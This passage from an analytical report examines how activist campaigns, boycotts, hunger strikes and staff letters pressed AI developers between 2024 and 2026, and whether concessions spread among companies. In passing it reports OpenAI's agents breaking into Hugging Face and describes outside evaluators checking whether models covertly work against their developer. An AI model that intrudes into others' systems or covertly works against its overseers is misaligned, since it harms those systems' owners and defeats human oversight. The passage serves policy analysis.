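Investors may still push harder for growth than campaigners can push for restraint. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on news that its third-quarter revenue had grown by about 45 percent, and that traders had already expected a weak quarter. The 4 percent fall was at least four times the fall in share price that King and Soule found for a typical protest, though prediction markets are not share prices. A delay that reduced growth could therefore cost shareholders more than the bad publicity it was meant to avoid.

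Anthropic warned shareholders that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Extra caution at Anthropic does little to reduce that risk, so shareholders who take it seriously have a financial reason to want rivals to be more careful too.

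## What have small groups obtained from AI developers?

Between 2024 and early December 2026, no campaign clearly caused a delay, and campaigns won few safety documents. Delays should be rare if a document burdens a developer so much less than a month's delay does, but campaigners should then win documents fairly often. The two best-supported successes are a change to OpenAI's terms for departing staff and AI companies' endorsement of a letter from their own employees.

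### Deciding who deserves the credit

A campaign deserves credit for a change if the change came soon after the demand, the company's statements connect it to the complaint, and no other explanation is as good. Relying on the company's statements is a little unfair to campaigners, because companies have a reason to name another cause: admitting that they gave in invites more demands. Campaigners, however, may be tempted to overstate their influence, since victories attract recruits and donors.

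In the table, credit is strong if the evidence meets all three standards, partial if other pressures pushed the same way at the same time, and weak if little more than the order of events supports it.

| Campaign and tactic | People involved | Demand | What the company did | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit terms, May 2024 (publicity) | A few former employees and a journalist | Let former staff criticise the company | Dropped the terms | Strong |
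| Cognition, 2024 (publicity) | The Midas Project, then newly founded | Adopt a safety policy | No policy known to have followed | None |
| xAI, 2025 (monitoring) | The Midas Project | Publish the safety framework it had promised | Published it three months late | Weak |
| Google DeepMind, summer 2025 (protest and letter) | A few dozen protesters, 60 parliamentarians | Publish safety reports on time | Denied breaking its promises, but later reported sooner | Weak |
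| Anthropic, September 2025 (hunger strike) | One | Stop at once | Did not respond | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (hunger strike) | Two | Promise a conditional pause | Did not respond, though its chief executive later spoke in favour of a collective pause | Weak |
| QuitGPT, early 2026 (boycott) | Over 1.5 million, by its own count | Cancel ChatGPT subscriptions | OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract | Partial |
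| San Francisco, March 2026 (march) | Up to 200 | Promise a conditional pause | No direct reply | None |
| San Francisco, July 2026 (march) | 200 to 400 | Promise a conditional pause | No direct reply | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 (staff letter) | Over 1,100 | Government support for a way to slow AI | Companies endorsed it | Strong for the endorsement |
| OpenAI, October 2026 (rally) | About two dozen | Action by Congress | No known change | None |
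| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 (rallies and blockade) | About three dozen | A ban on AI that improves itself | No known change | None |
| Anthropic, from late November 2026 (hunger strike) | One, joined by a second | Any one of eight conditions | None met by 2 December | None |

Most of these groups have very little money. PauseAI, a federation of campaign groups that wants a halt to frontier development, stresses in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it built its movement cheaply. Its British branch had funding only until mid-2026, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* put the shortfall at £25,000. Anthropic took in that much about every 15 seconds in the third quarter. Pull the Plug, a British group founded around the start of 2026, has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva's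 *Pull the plug*.

### Two contracts that OpenAI changed

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, refused. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Sam Altman replied the next day that the clause about shares should never have been in the papers. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it released them from the promise and would not take their shares.

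The evidence that pressure caused the change is about as strong as such evidence gets. OpenAI acted within days, the change matched the complaint, and Altman addressed the complaint directly. Two of the company's best-known safety researchers had resigned that same week, which drew more attention to the story, but their departure alone gave OpenAI no reason to rewrite its exit agreements. OpenAI also gave up little, since it said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it needed to recruit people who would read about the terms. Still, the change left former staff freer to speak, and in June several of them signed a public letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns about risk.

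The Pentagon contract is a more complicated case because two other disputes came before it. QuitGPT began in early 2026 by urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the use of OpenAI's technology by US immigration enforcement.

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. It didn't, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

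The boycott then grew quickly. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile apps, estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. QuitGPT soon claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who had only signed up or shared the appeal. Even if all of them had cancelled a paid subscription, they would have been about 3 percent of the roughly 50 million subscribers OpenAI then reported.

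On 2 March Altman said OpenAI had rushed its Pentagon deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the systems without a further change to the contract.

The boycott deserves only part of the credit for this. The timing fits and Altman conceded the criticism, but employees at OpenAI and Google were also objecting in public, and lawyers had pointed out gaps in the original wording. OpenAI depends on a small number of researchers and may have worried more about them than about subscribers. Critics also thought the word "intentionally" gave the Pentagon considerable discretion. OpenAI made no comparable concession on QuitGPT's original complaints, which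 were about the donation and immigration enforcement.

The amended contract did not affect how quickly OpenAI trained its next model. Many of the people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, so their business went to another frontier developer.

### Campaigns for safety documents

Tyler Johnston's group, the Midas Project, ran its first large campaign in 2024. It wanted Cognition, a small company that makes a software-writing AI agent called Devin, to adopt a policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Volunteers posted about the company online and contacted people connected with it. Johnston explained that a new group needed a campaign it could win, and that animal welfare groups had also started small. He said the group planned to continue until it won, but there is no clear evidence that the campaign succeeded.

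A supporter of the idea objected at the time that Cognition built its product on other companies' models, so even a victory would have had little to do with the most dangerous systems. Another commenter doubted that a company selling to businesses would care about public opinion. Johnston answered that animal campaigners had done especially well against catering firms, which had a few large customers, such as universities, that could each take away a multi-million-dollar contract.

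The Midas Project later began checking whether larger developers kept promises they had already made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. xAI produced a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish the framework within three months. In May, The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed its deadline, and the press reported it. xAI published a finished version in August.

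This kind of monitoring takes a small group little effort, since it only asks the company to do what it has already promised. But it is hard to know how much the monitoring contributed here. xAI published the document three months after the complaint, and at the end of July it had signed the safety chapter of a European code of practice that also calls for such a framework. It may have been planning to publish anyway and just been late.

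In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Earlier, during OpenAI's litigation with Elon Musk, the company's lawyers had subpoenaed Johnston for information about his group's funding and its communications about OpenAI's corporate restructuring. OpenAI was entitled to seek evidence through the court, but answering a subpoena takes a small organisation time and money.

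PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind was also about a missing document, the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without one, published a short report on 16 April, and added some information about outside testing on 28 April. PauseAI argued that this broke the promises Google made in Seoul, and protested outside the company's London office on 30 June. It also publicised a letter in which parliamentarians from across the UK urged Demis Hassabis to honour the company's commitments. Sixty had signed by late August. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

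PauseAI's protest can't have caused Google to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared two months earlier. Any effect the campaign had on Google's disclosures would have come later. Google published a safety report alongside Gemini 3 Pro that November. PauseAI's pressure may have helped, but California had passed a law in September that would soon require large developers to publish such reports by the time they released a model. Journalists and researchers had also criticised gaps in Google's disclosures in April, before PauseAI protested.

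### Hunger strikes and "I think so"

On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He wanted the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their work on frontier AI immediately. He lasted 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes. Within days of his start, Michaël Trazzi, who had worked in AI research, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet flew from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi stopped after he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

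The strikers wanted their protest to be harder to ignore than an ordinary demonstration. Trazzi, who had been to a short PauseAI protest, told Transformer that you pressure a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying." The strikes attracted reporters, but Morgan (2026) reported in *Inside the AI resistance* that neither company responded.

Trazzi's demand was much smaller than Reichstadter's. According to *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Hassabis said something close to this four months later, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed him in Davos on 20 January 2026 (date from Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026). She asked, in substance, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew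 that every other company and every country would pause too, and he answered "I think so".

Stop the AI Race, the group Trazzi later organised, cites this answer on its website, and it is the closest any street protest has come to getting what it asked for. It still falls short, because Hassabis said only what he would favour, not what DeepMind would do, which is what Trazzi had asked. Chang's question also included countries, which makes the condition harder to meet. Hassabis was also replying to a journalist and gave no sign that he had the strike in mind.

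Hassabis's other remarks that week suggest that he would have given the same answer without it. In a joint appearance with Dario Amodei, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, and Amodei replied "I would prefer that", according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*. Hassabis thought a slowdown would need coordination, and Amodei said he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology, as Observer reported in *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). The two men took much the same position, although strikers had asked Hassabis's company for a conditional promise and Amodei's for an immediate stop.

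One critic of the DeepMind strike thought Trazzi should instead have asked Hassabis to urge governments to stop all the companies, since the others were very unlikely to agree to a pause unless the US government told them to. Employees of the AI companies made a similar request ten months later, with more success.

### The marches

The next big protest in San Francisco, on 21 March 2026, extended Trazzi's demand to Amodei, Altman and Musk. Trazzi counted nearly 200 marchers, a figure Futurism also used. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Three weeks earlier, about 300 people had marched past AI companies' offices in London, also calling on chief executives to support a pause. PauseAI (2026) described that march as the largest ever held specifically about AI.

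In June, Anthropic said a real pause would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could check, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The Anthropic Institute expects that the company would join a verified pause, which is close to what the marchers demand. But Trazzi objects in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that expecting to do something isn't the same as committing to it. Financial Express found that the companies had not replied directly to his group.

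Three days after the July march, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch and could lead the labs to coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. The march may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Few executives write a detailed regulatory proposal in three days, and Hassabis had been talking about coordination since at least January. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* connects his proposal with "Plan A", a proposal by influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay.

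Later protests made larger demands and drew fewer people. On 17 September dozens marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's and then to City Hall, where they urged the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. They also urged employees of both companies to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Jacob Coxon, the best-known person to leave that month, had resigned from Anthropic before the march. In October, Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate, civil rights and union leaders had launched in August, organised rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, including one outside OpenAI. The main aim of that rally, KQED reported, was federal legislation, which OpenAI had no power to grant.

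### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 people at AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it came out in late July 2026, and more than 1,200 had signed by 30 July. The signatories urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios, and AI companies then endorsed the letter.

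The endorsements were clearly a response to the letter. The signatories also had an advantage over street protesters, because the companies would struggle to replace them. But the letter was easy for a company to support, because it asked the US government to act and didn't require any signatory's employer to slow down in the meantime.

It is harder to say whether the letter changed any executive's mind. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July, and Fortune reported that the incident alarmed people inside and outside the labs. Anthropic had set out its conditions for a pause in June, and Hassabis had proposed his standards body two weeks before the letter. The employees may have been expressing a view their employers already held, or they may have made it safer for the executives to express it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Hassabis said the details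 needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

### Demands to stop

The campaigns around Anthropic's stock-market listing have asked for much more than a statement. The radio station KALW reported that members of Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience, sang outside Anthropic's headquarters on 17 November, and that the company did not immediately reply to the station's request for comment (*Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week*, 2026). Two rallies took place at the building on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. Stop AI blockaded the building, and police arrested and cited four people (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026).

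The other group at the Anthropic protest, Ban RSI, wanted a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. About three dozen people from the two groups had gathered by 11 o'clock, according to UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*. Blockades at other companies were no more successful. In February 2025, police arrested three people for trespassing at a Stop AI protest demanding that OpenAI shut down. OpenAI had not commented when KTVU published *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

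A few days after the listing, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet only two of them itself. It could both halt all AI research, development and training and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty, or it could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. The other conditions include government action, a collapse of civil infrastructure and a decline in his own health, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

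The warning label is a clever demand because Anthropic has already told investors that advanced AI could endanger humanity. The company would have to repeat that warning to every user, which would take almost no work but might put off customers. Callender also offers Anthropic a reward for agreeing, since he says he would then move on to OpenAI. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that his leverage was the "bad press" Anthropic would get if he had to go without food for 40 days or more. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was on his tenth day on 2 December. The precedent isn't encouraging, since Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike brought plenty of press but no concession.

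### Where the results fall

This table sorts the results by the kind of pressure and by what changed. The ratings show how far each change can be credited to the pressure, so a minor change can have a strong rating.

| Pressure | Disclosure | Terms | Public statements | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street protest and hunger strikes | None | None | Weak: Hassabis on a collective pause | None |
| Publicity and monitoring | Weak: xAI's framework, Google's later reports | Strong: OpenAI's exit terms | None | None |
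| Customers | None | Partial: OpenAI's Pentagon contract | None | None |
| Staff | None | Partial: OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Strong: endorsements of the July letter | None |

Six of the sixteen cells are filled, and the pace column is empty. Developers paused in 2026, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave protest as a reason, so crediting the marches would rely on timing alone.

Campaigners answer that it is too early to expect results. Trazzi plans to get the promises first. "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause… we can enforce this," he said in March, as exchange4media reported in *'Stop the AI Race'* (2026). PauseAI argues that it is building an organised body of voters who care about catastrophic risk and would support any serious safety policy. It also thinks that believing a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling, because it stops people from trying. Joseph Miller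 of PauseAI UK pointed out in Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* that the London crowd had grown from a few dozen to about 300 in eight months.

Formosa Deportiva reported that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's public warning. But these surges followed alarming news, so the campaigns were ready to receive people whom events had already frightened. The new volunteers hadn't made San Francisco's crowds any larger by November, perhaps partly because the autumn protests fell on working days, while the March and July marches were on Saturdays.

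The promises are less dependable. Since January the heads of the leading companies have spoken more and more favourably about slowing down together, and campaigners can hold them to their public statements. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its written pledge to pause, less than five months after Reichstadter ended his strike outside its office. An executive's "I think so" should be even easier to abandon, so Trazzi was right to ask for a commitment instead.

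## Does pressure on one company change the others?

If Demis Hassabis promised to pause, the promise would bind only Google DeepMind, so its value to campaigners would depend on what the other developers did next. Companies that a campaign didn't name can copy the change (a form of spillover), do nothing, or take over the work or customers that the target gave up (displacement).

### Why a rival copies, waits or steps in

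The condition for a concession, C ≤ (p − q)H + R, needs one more term to cover companies that nobody has targeted. Let D be the profit a company could make by taking over what the target gave up. If it makes the same change as the target, it forgoes that profit, so it does best to copy when

C + D ≤ (p − q)H + R

C is again the cost of the change, H the harm that critics could do and R any reward. The chance that critics turn on the company is p if it doesn't copy the target and q if it does. If the condition fails, the company does nothing when D is close to zero and moves into the gap when D is large.

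Pressure on one company makes others more likely to change if they fear being next. Once one company has conceded, campaigners know they can win, and journalists can ask similar companies why they haven't done the same.

Shared suppliers and staff mostly lower C. A supplier that has changed its methods for one customer can serve the next more cheaply, as with cage-free eggs. AI developers also share specialists. For example, METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, and can take what it learns at one to the other. Researchers who change employers bring their expectations with them, and may leave a company that falls behind on safety.

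An opening in the market raises D, but only if the target has given up something its customers still want. Turning down a contract or delaying a model leaves business for rivals to take over, while publishing a safety report does not.

### Naming companies in an audit

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in AI. It followed up *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* used photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

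The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 without the company names, and published it with the names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
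| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Unknown |

All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of the December letter. IBM roughly halved its error rate, and the other two cut theirs by about 90%. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had error rates about as high as those of the named companies a year earlier.

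Naming the companies very probably caused much of their improvement, because IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. The evidence that naming them didn't affect other companies is weaker. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they could have improved from a worse starting point. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose these two at random, but picked Amazon because police were using its product and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades. With only five companies, ordinary differences between them could account for much of the gap. A test six months after publication would also miss improvements by any company that was slow to copy the others.

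The demand was also unusually easy to accept because fixing the errors made the products better. The named companies' overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. However, the fix was narrow. A later US government study tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

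### Climate plans and new shops

Studies of other industries have larger samples. *Responding to Public and Private Politics* (Erin Reid and Michael Toffel, 2009) examined whether large American companies would disclose their climate strategies to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that sends companies questionnaires on behalf of investors. Companies were more likely to disclose if activist shareholders had filed environmental resolutions against them or against other companies in their industry. The threat of state regulation had a similar effect, including on companies in industries the regulation would not cover.

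Reid and Toffel's study is good evidence of spillover, though companies in the same industry also share customers and bad news, and a statistical study can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of shared activists. Disclosure spread between companies, but Reid and Toffel did not show that the companies emitted less as a result.

*Information Spillovers from Protests against Corporations*, by Lori Yue, Hayagreeva Rao and Paul Ingram (2013), examines how protests against new Walmart stores affected the decisions of Target, a competitor that could gain from Walmart's trouble. The paper treats protests as information that Target can use to judge how a town will receive a large chain store before it commits money to one.

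If residents protest against a Walmart because they dislike all large chain stores, Target can expect protests too, but if they object only to Walmart and it withdraws, Target may be able to open there without a rival. The three researchers had found in an earlier study that Walmart abandoned about two thirds of the proposals that drew protests.

AI campaigns also differ in whether they target one company or several. QuitGPT complained about OpenAI's president and the company's government work, and many of the users who left went to Claude. The marchers in San Francisco took one demand to several companies, so none of them could treat it as a rival's problem. So far the difference hasn't mattered much, because none of those companies granted the demand.

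### Project Maven and police face recognition

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with software. Google supplied some of the software under a contract that the head of its cloud business valued at $9 million. After the press reported the work in March 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

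The Pentagon continued the project without Google. Palantir and Anduril, which both seek out military work, took on parts of it. Their staff had chosen to work for defence contractors, so a similar revolt was unlikely. Employee protests did spread from Google to Microsoft, where workers objected in 2019 to a contract to supply headsets to the army, but the chief executive defended the contract and the company kept it.

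By 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract was about $1.3 billion. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That July the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

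Pressure over police face recognition had more mixed results. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on the technology within four days. IBM said on 8 June that it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product. The next day, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

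The dates suggest that each announcement made it harder for the next company to stay silent. But the protests put pressure on all three at once, and civil liberties groups had been pressing Amazon over its police sales since 2018, so we can't tell how much of the change came from companies copying each other. Stopping these sales also cost the three companies little, since none of them depended on police customers. Specialist vendors that did depend on them kept selling, including Clearview AI, which lets police search billions of photographs collected from the internet.

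Amazon extended its halt indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it had sounded, because in 2023 the company agreed to supply the British government with a biometrics system that can match faces. In September 2025 US immigration enforcement signed a contract with Clearview worth several million dollars. The large companies' restrictions have lasted longer than Google's principles did, but police forces can still buy face recognition.

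### How safety frameworks spread

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included its promise to pause. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework in December. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI told the US government that the framework covered four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act autonomously. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

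At the summit, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. METR counted 12 companies with published policies in 2025. One developer had adopted the idea in 2023, and most of its main American competitors had adopted it less than two years later.

Rivalry was only part of the reason safety frameworks spread. Before a summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and it later organised the Seoul commitments with the South Korean government. The team that became METR also promoted frameworks from outside the companies. Their spread therefore doesn't show that pressing Anthropic alone would have changed what the other developers did.

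The companies also copied the form of these policies more closely than the content. Each developer chooses its own danger levels and can revise them. By the time OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it had dropped persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and added AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model at its High level, and during development as well for one at its Critical level.

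The Seoul signatories promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. A commitment to stop can therefore spread among companies, at least on paper and while the danger still seems remote.

Exceptions to that commitment spread too. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. All three companies had made their restraint depend in some way on their competitors.

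Companies continue to copy each other's written rules. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited comments for six weeks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the draft says that models must never resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic's published rules already had a similar rule on shutdown. Neither rule limits how quickly a company can build the next model.

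### The pledge to let evaluators in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps towards slower development: outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between developers on pace, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, promising evaluators permanent employee-level access. Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

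No campaign had forced Anthropic's pledge, so OpenAI was copying a leader's voluntary change. OpenAI followed very quickly, but it had its own reasons to act. It needed to restore trust after the Hugging Face attack, and the White House Accord, which it signed later in September, also called for outside assessment of safety controls.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table shows the work of the four organisations it chose and the main limit on each. These descriptions come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

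| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
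| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge.

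Still, this is much more access than outsiders had before. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or around 500 working days. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

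In the best-known outside review of Anthropic this autumn, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff, and concluded in November that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the review had begun well before the company's pledge and was separate from the promised evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review therefore shows that Anthropic will let outsiders examine sensitive matters, but not whether it has kept its promise of permanent access.

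In late November, OpenAI went further than Anthropic on one kind of disclosure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that it published data on how the perplexity of its models has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same data and proposed using it to help pace frontier development. By early December, those developers had had only a week or two to respond.

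### Why inspection spreads and slowing down does not

A company gives up little by agreeing to inspection, and its rivals gain no advantage. If OpenAI lets evaluators in, Google gains no customers by refusing them, and may look as if it has something to hide. But if OpenAI delays a model, Google can sell its own to customers who would have bought OpenAI's, and has a better chance of leading the market. So D is near zero for inspection and large for a slowdown.

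Developers evidently think in these terms. Anthropic said after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place", according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei responded to the list by citing steps that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

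Companies will promise to stop while they think they are unlikely to have to. The earlier estimate from Gan's model is that a month's delay that rivals don't match would cost Anthropic about $27.5 billion in market value. If Anthropic sees a one in a thousand chance that a promise will require such a delay, the promise has an expected cost of $27.5 million, and at one in ten, the expected cost is $2.75 billion. As models approach the danger levels in the frameworks, each developer has a stronger reason to add an exception to its promise, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

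Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework or named an evaluator. A slowdown, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, is much harder to prove, so a company that slows down may get little relief from its critics. In that case p and q are close, and other companies benefit less from copying the slowdown.

Commitments to allow inspection can also weaken as more companies adopt them. OpenAI could match Anthropic's pledge in September and then decide in November how much access to give. A pledge to delay training by six weeks is less open to interpretation, though a company can still choose when the six weeks start. Anthropic announced such a delay only on 30 November, so in early December it was too soon to know whether any rival would match it.

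Inspection might eventually make it easier for rivals to copy a slowdown, by reducing the secrecy that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. For that, evaluators would have to measure how fast a company is advancing, but OpenAI's four assessors are there to study misbehaviour and safeguards. METR's review of Anthropic did measure speed, but the company removed much of the detail before publication. McCandlish said this was because the detail was commercially sensitive and because an account of what was speeding Anthropic up could help its rivals go faster too.

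## Which developer should a campaign choose?

Rivals are more likely to copy a developer that lets inspectors in than one that slows down, so the best company to press depends on what the campaign wants. A campaign can choose the most capable developer, the one furthest behind on safety, the one that claims to care most about safety, or all the leading developers at once. Few groups that press AI companies can afford two campaigns at a time.

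### Whom activists usually choose

Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, built a model of an environmental campaign and tested it on American campaigns between 1988 and 2003. According to Breitinger and Bonardi (2016), in *Private Politics Daily*, they studied 552 campaigns against 273 companies and found that activists were less likely to target smaller, less visible companies. Breitinger and Bonardi found much the same pattern in everyday criticism online and in the press. Among 451 multinational companies between 2006 and 2009, critics concentrated on large, well-known firms, especially those close to consumers or in controversial industries such as tobacco and mining.

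Lenox and Eesley also argue that activists should prefer companies with little spare cash. Harming a rich company takes more resources, and the company can pay for lawyers and public relations staff to fight back. The ideal target would therefore be famous and short of money. Anthropic became a poor match for this description in November 2026, when it raised more than $100 billion.

Activists don't necessarily choose the companies that do the most harm. The sociologist Tim Bartley looked for reports of anti-sweatshop activism against 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies between 1993 and 2000. Companies that relied heavily on foreign factories weren't necessarily more likely to attract this activism. He concluded that visibility and a good overall reputation may make a company more "shameable", according to Pro Bono Australia's *Corporate Giants Easy Target for Activists*.

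All these findings are about which companies activists target, and that is weak evidence of which ones give in. Targeting a famous company brings activists press coverage and recruits even if the company changes nothing.

### The most capable developer

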